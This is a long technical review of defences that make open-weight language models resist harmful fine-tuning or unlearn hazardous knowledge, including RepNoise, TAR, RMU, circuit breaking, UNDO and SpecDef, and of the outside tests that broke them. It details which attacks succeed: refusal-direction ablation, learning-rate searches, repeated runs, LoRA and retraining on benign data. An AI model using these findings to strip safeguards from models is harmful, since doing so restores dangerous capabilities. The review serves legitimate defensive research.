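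The team also tried attacks designed with the defence in mind. In one, they mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data, as a hostile customer of a fine-tuning API might. When 20% of the data was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6%, but SEAM's rose only to 9.5%. In another, they added a separate loss for useful tasks to the attack, a case that the two-weight example cannot represent. Harmfulness was similar, at 9.4%, and ability was 44.6%. The largest weight they gave to that loss was 0.2, so an attack that balances the two goals more carefully might do better. The paper leaves attacks that preserve ability to further work.

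Training a collapsed model on 10,000 harmless, harmful or mixed examples did not repair it. But an attacker loses only one copy and one training run, and can start again from the original download with gentler training settings. Wang's team tested this with very low learning rates and up to 50,000 steps. Harmfulness peaked at 9.9%, just under their threshold, and the longest runs ended in collapse.

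One attack succeeded without any harmful fine-tuning. It finds a direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusing and edits the weights to remove it. SEAM's trap depends on an attacker following the harmful gradient, which this method never does. The attack worked on 98% or 99% of requests for both the hardened and original models. After the team trained the hardened model on 500 more varied refusals, the attack's success rate fell to 36%.

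## Does unlearning remove a capability or only hide it?

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's weights, whereas hardening leaves it there and makes it hard to reach. If unlearning only hides the facts, an attacker should be able to recover them with far less data than it would take to teach them from scratch. Most unlearning methods train on a forget set, which covers what the developer wants removed, and a retain set of ordinary text, which helps preserve everything else the model has learned.

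### Gradient ascent and its bounded variant

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss on a text, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which amounts to minimizing

L_GA = E[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here x is a question from the forget set, y is its answer, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) still lists gradient ascent among the most widely used unlearning methods.

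A logarithm has no lower bound. Each tenfold cut in the probability lowers the loss by another 2.3, so going from one in a million to one in ten million counts as much as going from a half to a twentieth. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and this damages the model's other abilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. They used a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When they used gradient ascent to make the model forget 1% of the authors, the results were best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply.

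Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), puts a floor under the loss:

L_NPO = (2/β) E[ log(1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β) ]

where π_ref is the original model and β is a positive number that controls how quickly the pressure fades. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied, for each example, by

W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

which equals 1 at the start. With β = 1, W has dropped to about 0.02 by the time an answer is a hundred times less likely than it was, so training mostly leaves that answer alone. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, and NPO only in proportion to its logarithm.

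Combined with a retain loss, NPO could make the model forget 50% or even 90% of the authors, while earlier methods struggled with 10%. The score for forgetting compares the model's outputs with those of a model that never saw those authors. Both losses also depend only on output probabilities, so although either method may change any weight, neither loss requires a change where the fact is stored.

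### RMU: drowning out the signal

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the WMDP questions. Its loss is

L_RMU = E_forget[ ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖² ] + α E_retain[ ‖h_θ(t) − h_θ₀(t)‖² ]

where h_θ(t) is the model's activation at one chosen layer for token t, and θ₀ is the original model. The vector u points in a random direction, which stays fixed throughout, and the number c makes the target large. The first term drives the activations for hazardous text towards that one meaningless point. The second holds the activations for ordinary text where they were. Li and colleagues found that oversized activations in an early layer are hard for later layers to process.

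RMU changes very little of the network, updating only the feed-forward weights (the part of each layer usually credited with storing facts) in a chosen layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B, these were layers 5, 6 and 7. Later layers keep their original weights, including any hazardous facts stored there, but no longer receive usable input on hazardous subjects.

The immediate results were good. Zephyr's WMDP-Bio score fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The MMLU loss was concentrated in related subjects. On the virology questions, its score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about what guessing would get.

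To check for leftover knowledge, Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts, tried on just two questions, jailbroke the original Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Even so, they conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it alters only three layers. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its score recovered. They had designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it just before serving a model.

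### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended the idea from a body of knowledge to harmful answers in general. Circuit breaking is meant to derail a model while it is producing such an answer, even if a trick has got it past its refusal. The loss is

L = c_s · max(0, cos(h_θ(x_s), h_θ₀(x_s))) + c_r · ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_θ₀(x_r)‖

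with x_s a harmful text and x_r a harmless one. The cosine is 1 when the new activation points the same way as the original and 0 when the two are at right angles. The maximum stops training from pushing past a right angle. At step t of T, the two weights are

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

so training starts entirely on harmful text and finishes with equal weight on both terms. The team also tried RMU's fixed random target, but training failed to converge.

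In the main experiments, they applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA adapters in layers 0 to 20, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. The model's original weights stayed unchanged, and the layers after 20 had no adapters. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate across ten kinds of test, most of them jailbreaks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on MMLU. These attacks manipulated the model's inputs or activations but did not change its weights. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon reported a 100% success rate with a modified version of one of them.

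A right angle is also weak evidence that information has been removed. Rotating the vector (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3). The cosine similarity between the two is 0, but reversing the rotation recovers the original exactly. The circuit-breaking loss is equally low whether training has destroyed the harmful activations or scrambled them in a way that further training could reverse.

| Method | What training pushes towards | Weights it changes | What it leaves in place |
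|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Ever lower probability for the unwanted answer | Potentially all | Anything that doesn't affect the outputs |
| NPO | The same, with fading pressure | Potentially all | Anything that doesn't affect the outputs |
| RMU | One large random vector at one layer | Feed-forward weights in three layers | Every other layer |
| Circuit breaking | Activations at right angles to the originals | Adapters in layers 0 to 20 | The original weights under the adapters, and all later layers |

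### Why a low score proves little

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed it only if the final weights would have come out the same, apart from chance, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols,

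I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) the weights after unlearning and I the mutual information between them.

A low test score shows only that the model doesn't give the right answer when asked in a particular format. The model may have lost the fact, a late layer may be suppressing it, or an early layer may be garbling the question so that later layers never retrieve the fact. Linear probes can't settle the matter either, because they read activations, and a fact stored in later weights doesn't appear in the activations if the garbled question fails to retrieve it.

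Small changes to a question can sometimes show that unlearning has hidden a capability rather than removed it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another method, LLMU, and found that simply rephrasing the questions, or first showing the model five worked examples, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. That data contained none of the missing knowledge, so the model must still have had it.

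Researchers have been slow to change how they measure unlearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) proposes a new unlearning method but still measures success on hazardous knowledge by lower WMDP accuracy than RMU. The method may well suppress knowledge better than RMU, but this test doesn't establish whether it removes any.

### Retraining on some of the facts

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forgotten material and watching how fast it recovers is a natural test, but it has a flaw. If the score comes back, the training may have uncovered the old knowledge or simply taught it again. Deeb and Roger got around this by splitting the facts:

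1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on one part, T.
4. Test it on the other part, V, which it hasn't seen since the unlearning.

If the V facts return, they were in the weights all along, since nothing in T could have taught them.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each run retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. The team tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers, at strengths that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was meant to keep. They then calculated

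recovery rate = (V accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (V accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. This slightly overstates how much the attacker recovered, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 75%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%, or 82% of the original's lead over guessing. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model scored only 25% on the material it was supposed to retain, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years. They also tested a model that Rosati's group had hardened with RepNoise. After a wider search of training settings, its accuracy on the unseen facts matched that of the original model given the same retraining.

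The result was different when the team fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names and birth years, then unlearned those. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never seen the facts reached as much as 31.2% after the same retraining, so hidden knowledge could explain little of the recovery for those two methods. Facts added by fine-tuning may be stored more superficially and be easier to remove. That would make them a poor stand-in for knowledge from pretraining. Results on TOFU therefore call for caution, because models also learn about its invented authors through fine-tuning.

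The test can prove that knowledge was hidden but not that it was removed, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering T might do nothing for V. Deeb and Roger checked a milder version of this problem. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of those birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the hidden ones fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on part of them brought it back to 83%.

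### Two models with the same outputs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues studied the unlearning of skills instead of facts. They pretrained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities in both languages, until the KL divergence between their outputs was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. They also trained a model with random starting weights to match the oracle in the same way.

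Next they trained all three on Korean for 500 steps, at ten learning rates, and recorded the best result an attacker could have had. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, showed the same pattern. The two copies had nearly the same outputs before this training, so the difference must have come from what their starting weights still contained.

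### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

A developer who wants to unlearn something has no oracle to copy, but does have an unlearned model. Lee and colleagues therefore used that as the teacher and trained a student with random weights to match it, a procedure known as distillation. The student minimizes

E[ D(p_teacher ‖ p_student) ]

over unlabelled pretraining text, where D is the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities.

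The student can learn only what shows up in those probabilities. Suppose that, after unlearning, the teacher gives every token about the same probability on Korean text. The student still trains on that text, but its targets carry almost no information about which word comes next. Any knowledge of Korean left in the teacher's weights doesn't affect the loss, so the student doesn't learn it. Knowledge that still affects the teacher's outputs can pass to the student, so the result depends on how well the unlearning worked. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left a worse balance between wanted and unwanted skills than a method that maximizes entropy, and distillation after RMU gave weaker protection.

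The students generally relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the unlearned teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Matching that model is the most this approach can offer, because an attacker can still teach the skill to a model that never had it.

A full copy took as many update steps as the original pretraining. To save some of that, the team developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

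θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old model to erase. Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took longer. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That compute is in addition to what was used to train the original model.

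The evidence on a realistic model is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. That UNDO run used an α of only 0.25. At 0.6, the value used in the small experiments, MMLU accuracy ended at 25%, no better than guessing. The researchers attribute these losses to too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data, whereas the small language model had needed about 35% of its own. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used.

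At that scale, distillation after unlearning is much closer to a new training run than to an edit. It replaces most or all of the weights and needs pretraining-scale data and computing power, which few people outside the original developer have. However, a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one can unlearn the dangerous material first with little extra work.

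## How long do hardened and unlearned weights withstand tampering?

The teams that invented RepNoise, TAR and the main unlearning methods also produced most of the published results for them. In later tests by other researchers, these defences usually failed within tens or hundreds of steps. Running the original attack a few more times was sometimes enough to break them.

### Repeating the RepNoise and TAR tests

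In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the models that the RepNoise and TAR teams had released. They mostly used the kinds of fine-tuning that those teams had claimed their models could withstand, and varied the test conditions a little at a time.

The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi's team shuffled the examples, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of these runs, so the original results were genuine. But at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as an undefended Llama-2 model subjected to the same attack.

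They reran three attacks from the original TAR paper. According to that paper, two had failed completely and one had brought the WMDP-Bio score back to about 45%. Over five runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the score of the original Llama 3 model.

An attacker needs only one success. If a single run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

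1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 30%, five runs give an 83% chance. A defence that holds in most runs can therefore still be weak.

| Change in the test | RepNoise | TAR (biology model) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data, five runs | Worst run about as harmful as the undefended model at two of three learning rates | Best run above 60% on WMDP-Bio in all three attacks |
| Standard training software instead of the authors' own | Attacks succeeded more consistently | Attacks were generally more stable |
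| Slightly different learning-rate schedule | – | Recovery became reliable |
| Training on harmless data only | 100 examples largely restored harmful answers | Data from the retain set largely restored the score |
| Questions in chat format, no training | – | First version rose from about 25% to over 45% |

The result for the learning-rate schedule suggests how TAR works. In two of the published attacks, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large. Qi's team suspected that these updates broke the model, so it could no longer learn anything well. If so, TAR protects a model mainly by making the start of training unstable, and an attacker who avoids that instability meets little resistance.

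In the conference version of the paper, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) concluded from the results with harmless data that neither method removes the information it targets. Doshi and Stickland's results from training on unrelated data suggested the same about RMU.

### The revised biology model

The first TAR biology model's WMDP score rose from 25% to over 45% without any tampering. In the usual test, the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it rates most likely as its next token. Qi's team instead put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format, let the model answer freely, and had GPT-4o or a person identify its choice. The model scored higher this way, so the usual test had overstated how much it had unlearned.

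In October 2024, independently of these findings, the TAR team released a replacement. They had discovered that many biology examples had got into the retain set, so they removed those examples and trained a new version. Its score no longer rose with the chat format. Qi's team used this version for their main tests at the TAR team's request, and the fine-tuning results above apply to it.

The new model had other problems, as a wider set of tests revealed:

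| Test | Original Llama 3 | First TAR model | Revised TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

Perplexity here measures how poorly another language model, GPT-2, predicts the answers, and high values usually mean garbled text. The questions were as basic as "What is microbiology?" Removing biology from the retain set had made the defence more thorough, but the defence now also covered biology the model was supposed to keep.

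The MMLU score fell by about 11 points while the mathematics score fell almost to zero, because a model can pick the right letter and still be unable to write out a calculation. Both TAR models also complied with general harmful requests more often than the original Llama 3 did, perhaps because the extra training had eroded its refusals. A developer who measured only WMDP and MMLU would have missed both problems.

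### Searching for the worst case

Qi's team adjusted a few attacks by hand. Hossain and colleagues automated the search for attack settings in their test suite, TamperBench. They tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Two of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless text, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and the ninth altered its internal representations. For each fine-tuning attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings per model. The ninth attack took seven or eight times as much compute, so they used only one setting.

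They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer as

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. After harmful tampering, for example, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% of requests, and its average ratings were 4.82 and 4.75. This gives 0.9 × 7.57 / 8, or about 0.85.

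For each of the 21 models, at least one attack scored above 0.74. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data worked nearly as well as the most effective attack, averaging 0.81 or 0.82 across the models compared with 0.84. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone does not protect a model.

These figures cover only attacks that stayed within the team's 10% cap on lost MMLU-Pro score. Without the cap, the worst-scoring attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. StrongREJECT can miss such damage because it gives high scores to answers that sound specific and convincing, whether or not they are correct.

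But the cap measures the loss relative to the model just before the attack, so it doesn't count any ability the defence itself has already removed. This matters for TAR, which had the lowest worst-case score of the defended models, 0.76 against 0.88 for the undefended one. The TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before the attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but a more forgiving grader raised the score to only 24%. TAR did make refusals more durable, since the attacked model refused 38% of harmful requests rather than 10%, but a developer would lose about half of the model's score on this exam in exchange.

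The other defences achieved less. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, had a worst-case score of 0.87, almost the same as with no defence. Hossain's team also applied each of seven defences to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Four of the seven, including CRL, changed the average score after harmful attacks by no more than 0.04 on the two models with safety training. Two others badly damaged the Llama models without making them safe. The team's version of TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Some of these failures may be due to the reimplementation, but RSN-Tune showed no benefit with either the team's version or the original code.

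Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, avoid the problem with the cap by including the model's absolute ability in the score. They test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and average

(1 − WMDP-Bio accuracy) × general ability

over the run. A defence therefore earns no credit for safety at a time when the model is useless. TAR came last of eleven models, with 0.145 against 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. The first factor averaged 0.917 for TAR, which means that the model got only about 8% of the biology questions right. Guessing would get 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations, scored 0.321. That is too close to the undefended model to count as an improvement, especially with only 100 questions per test.

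### How many steps it takes to recover biology knowledge

TamperBench's main results concern refusals. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces a defence called SpecDef, has the most direct comparison for hazardous knowledge. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biology material and counted the steps until the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy passed 60%. The lowest learning rate was 10⁻⁶, and the other columns are multiples of it. ELM is another unlearning method.

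| Model | Accuracy at start | Lowest rate | 5× | 8× | 10× | 30× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | about 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | not reached (56%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not reached (47%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | not reached (51%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
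| TAR | 29% | not reached (31%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

The figures are averages over three runs. "Not reached" means the average accuracy was still below 60% when the runs ended at 510 steps, and the figure in brackets is the accuracy at that point. For circuit breaking at the lowest rate, the results differed very widely between runs, which the average doesn't show.

Testing only at the lowest learning rate would suggest that RMU, RepNoise, NPO and TAR all survive more than 500 steps and that ELM is much weaker. At a rate five times higher, RMU and RepNoise lasted 40 steps, barely longer than ELM's 33. At the highest rate, RMU, circuit breaking and ELM were within three steps of one another. The counts seem to come from checks every ten steps, so differences this small mean little.

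An attacker can choose the learning rate, so the lowest number of steps in each row matters most. It was 66 for TAR, 40 for NPO, 30 for RepNoise, 23 for RMU and circuit breaking, and 20 for ELM. Even the unmodified model needed at least 10 steps, because it started at 48%, so the defences added 10 to 56 steps to the fastest attack. TAR was clearly the most durable of the six, and the order of the others depended partly on the learning rate.

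RepNoise's result is unlikely to come from a test biased against it, since Domenic Rosati led both this evaluation and the work that created RepNoise. However, his team originally designed RepNoise to block harmful answers, so this task is different and harder. The table also omits how much each defence reduced the model's general ability, and the TAR results above show how much that can change how a defence is judged.

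### Why authors report thousands of steps

Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of attack steps. In outside tests, defences last several hundred at best, and most of the counts in Rosati's table are lower still. Both results can be accurate, because a developer may report that an attack with particular settings failed even after 5,000 steps, while an outside tester looks for the settings that make an attack succeed soonest.

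An attack can run for many steps and still be weak. If the learning rate is too low, the model hardly changes. If the first few updates break the model, thousands more may not repair it, which is how TAR resisted some attacks.

Averages can hide successful attacks too. An earlier version of the TAR paper reported results against 28 attacks. Qi's team pointed out that, in the biology tests, 20 of these were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset and only two used LoRA. Both LoRA attacks got past the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 28% accuracy and two bring it back to 65%. The average is then only 31%, even though an attacker who tried all 28 would have succeeded twice.

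The choice of attacks also favours the defender. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of their attacks during early experiments and added others that broke intermediate versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it means that many of the attacks used to test the finished version are ones its developers had already tried to defend against. An outside attacker would start with the finished model and look for weaknesses the developers had missed.

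A fair test therefore starts with a precise claim, which Qi's team compare to a safe's rating. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though no safe is unbreakable. A claim about a model should likewise state which kinds of modification the defence covers and how much training it can withstand. Within those limits, testers should try a wide range of settings, repeat each attack with different random seeds, and design some attacks to target the way the defence works. They should report the worst result as well as the average, and run the same attacks on an undefended model for comparison.

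Testers should measure ability just as carefully, before and after the attack, using tasks that require written answers as well as multiple-choice exams. They should compare the attacked model with both the original and the defended model. TamperBench meets many of these requirements, but its main results use only one exam to measure ability and one setting for the ninth attack.

The claim should also make clear whether it covers tampering without fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that methods requiring no fine-tuning also defeat some of these defences. These methods largely defeat SEAM but are less effective against TAR.

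### Protection against accidents

A defence that is useless against a determined attacker might still help a company that fine-tunes a model for an honest purpose, because the company doesn't search 40 settings for the one that does the most harm, or repeat its training until the safeguards fail.

TamperBench offers some evidence that hardening can reduce the safety a model loses when it is fine-tuned on harmless text. After such fine-tuning, the average StrongREJECT score, where higher means more harmful, was 0.35 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.26 for the version with CRL. Both figures come from the most harmful fine-tuning settings the search found, so a typical company would probably see a smaller loss of safety with either model.

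Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. This is closer to what might happen if a few bad examples got into a company's dataset. They tuned the defences against this attack before testing. Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect, cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, all of these models scored at least 0.82. The tuned Booster also lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 points.

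RepNoise did worse in a comparable test, where fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most of its protection. Qi's team took those examples from earlier work on harmless data that weakens safety, so an ordinary dataset might do less damage, but a company can't easily tell which kind it has. Changing only the order of the examples could also make RepNoise fail, so a company that relied on it would still have to test every model it fine-tuned.

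## Is there a limit to slowing fine-tuning by changing the weights?

The defences in the recovery tests worked in different ways, but each failed once the attacker chose a suitable learning rate. A stronger defence would leave the attacker with no suitable rate. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues showed how a developer can come close to this by changing only the weights. They also proved that an attacker who knows about the change can reverse it with limited effort.

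### Curvature and the size of a training step

Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, the slope is a good guide only for a short distance, so a long step overshoots the low point and can leave the loss higher than before.

The Hessian describes this curvature, and its largest singular value, σ₁(H), gives the greatest curvature in any direction. If L is an upper limit on σ₁(H), a learning rate of 1/L is safe for ordinary gradient descent, but a rate above 2/L can make training diverge, so that the loss grows.

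Curvature also affects how many steps training takes. A standard guarantee for gradient descent is that

k = L² ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε²

steps are enough, where ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance from the starting weights to the place where training settles, and ε is how flat the loss must be before training counts as finished. Making L fifty times larger raises this count 2,500-fold. For Nesterov's accelerated method, the best of its kind on simple bowl-shaped losses, the count grows only with the square root of L, or about sevenfold.

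A defender could try to increase the distance instead, but a pretrained model usually starts close to good weights for a new task. Rosati and colleagues therefore focused on L. The formula gives a number of steps that is enough to complete training, but training can finish sooner, which weakens the formula's support for a defence.

### The same output from different weights

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b. Its target is 2 and its loss is ½(ab − 2)². When the output is 2, the largest curvature of the loss is a² + b².

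| Version | a | b | Output | Largest curvature | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1.414 | 1.414 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled | 14.14 | 0.1414 | 2 | 200 | 0.01 |

The balanced and rescaled models give the same output, but the largest stable learning rate is fifty times smaller for the rescaled one. When the output is slightly wrong, one step with learning rate η multiplies the error by about 1 − η(a² + b²). At a rate of 0.1, this factor is 0.6 for the balanced model, so its error shrinks, and −19 for the rescaled model, so its error changes sign and becomes nineteen times as large.

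This is a function-preserving reparameterization, a change from weights θ to weights θ′ such that

f_θ′(x) = f_θ(x) for every input x

People who only run the model see no difference, but people who train it do.

A smaller learning rate does not by itself slow training. At a rate of 0.005, the rescaled model corrects a small error in about one step because its gradients are also larger. Training slows when the model must also learn a weight whose loss has lower curvature. If we add a third weight c, with a separate loss of curvature 1, and train all three weights at the rate 1/L, the error in c falls by 25% per step in the balanced model but by only 0.5% in the rescaled one. Reducing that error to 1% of its starting value takes 17 steps in the first model and 919 in the second.

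### How SpecDef works

The weight matrices of a language model have singular values too, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its input in different directions. Rosati and colleagues proved that, in standard architectures, enlarging them can raise the curvature of the loss:

σ₁(H) ≥ q · σ₁(W)

Here W is one weight matrix, and q depends on the rest of the network, including how well its directions align with W's. If they align poorly, q can be close to zero and the bound guarantees little, so a developer may need to change several layers.

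Their method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), multiplies the largest singular values of chosen matrices by a number α. After each matrix, it adds a layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. If α is 1,000, a matrix that stretched some direction by 3 now stretches it by 3,000, and the added layer divides the result by 1,000. The main tests changed 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Processing ten layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B took less than 15 seconds.

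SpecDef relies on a practical minimum learning rate. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about 10⁻⁶, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If high curvature makes training diverge at every rate above that minimum, the attacker has no usable learning rate.

### What happened when the team fine-tuned protected models

The Llama-3.1-8B tests covered two attacks: relearning biology after unlearning it with ELM, and fine-tuning on harmful answers. The team also attacked GPT-OSS-20B using LoRA. Each cell below gives the average number of steps until the attack scored above 60% or the run diverged, followed by the average final score. A run counted as diverged when the model's perplexity doubled.

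| Attack | Learning rate | No SpecDef | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | 10⁻⁶ | 120 (62%) | 176 (42%), some diverged | 13 (20%), all diverged | 10 (22%), all diverged |
| Llama, biology | 10⁻⁵ | 26 (66%) | 16 (24%), all diverged | 10 (22%), all diverged | 10 (20%), all diverged |
| Llama, harmful answers | 10⁻⁶ | 293 (62%) | 33 (67%), some diverged | 13 (62%), some diverged | 10 (4%), all diverged |
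| Llama, harmful answers | 10⁻⁵ | 63 (65%) | 13 (62%), some diverged | 10 (27%), some diverged | 10 (3%), all diverged |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10⁻⁴ | 580 (61%) | 16 (67%), some diverged | 10 (26%), all diverged | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10⁻³ | 193 (62%) | 10 (26%), all diverged | 10 (0%), all diverged | – |

With SpecDef's α at one million, every Llama run diverged almost at once at all five learning rates tested. None of the earlier defences in the comparison had this effect. The team also tried three optimizers that adjust for curvature: Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. Muon did best against SpecDef, but every Muon run still diverged when α was 100,000.

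A smaller α can speed up harmful fine-tuning. At the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning took 293 steps on the unprotected Llama model but only 33 with α at 1,000. Larger singular values also produce larger gradients, which speed up training as long as the steps remain stable. The α a model needs also depends on the attack. An α of 10,000 made every biology run diverge, but some runs on harmful answers still succeeded. A developer would have to choose α with a wide margin and test it against many kinds of data.

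Scores on MMLU and three other benchmarks of ordinary ability changed by no more than one percentage point, even with α at one billion. This is expected, since the outputs are the same apart from rounding. TAR, by contrast, caused heavy losses.

SpecDef's main drawback is that it also blocks harmless training. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop version by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, described the method as a lock on training for any downstream task. SpecDef therefore fails the trainability condition for immunized models.

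### Slowing only the harmful task

A more selective approach comes from Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. The condition number κ is the largest singular value of the Hessian divided by the smallest. For a loss with a single smooth low point w*, gradient descent satisfies

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖w₀ − w*‖²

where w_t is the vector of weights after t steps. A large κ makes the right-hand side shrink slowly. Zheng's team wanted a model with a large κ for a harmful task and a small one for its original task.

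Their theory covers an attacker who leaves most of the model frozen and trains only a linear classifier on the features it produces. If K is the covariance of a dataset (how much its inputs vary in each direction, and together) and θ is a linear map that turns inputs into features, the Hessian for that classifier is

H = θᵀKθ

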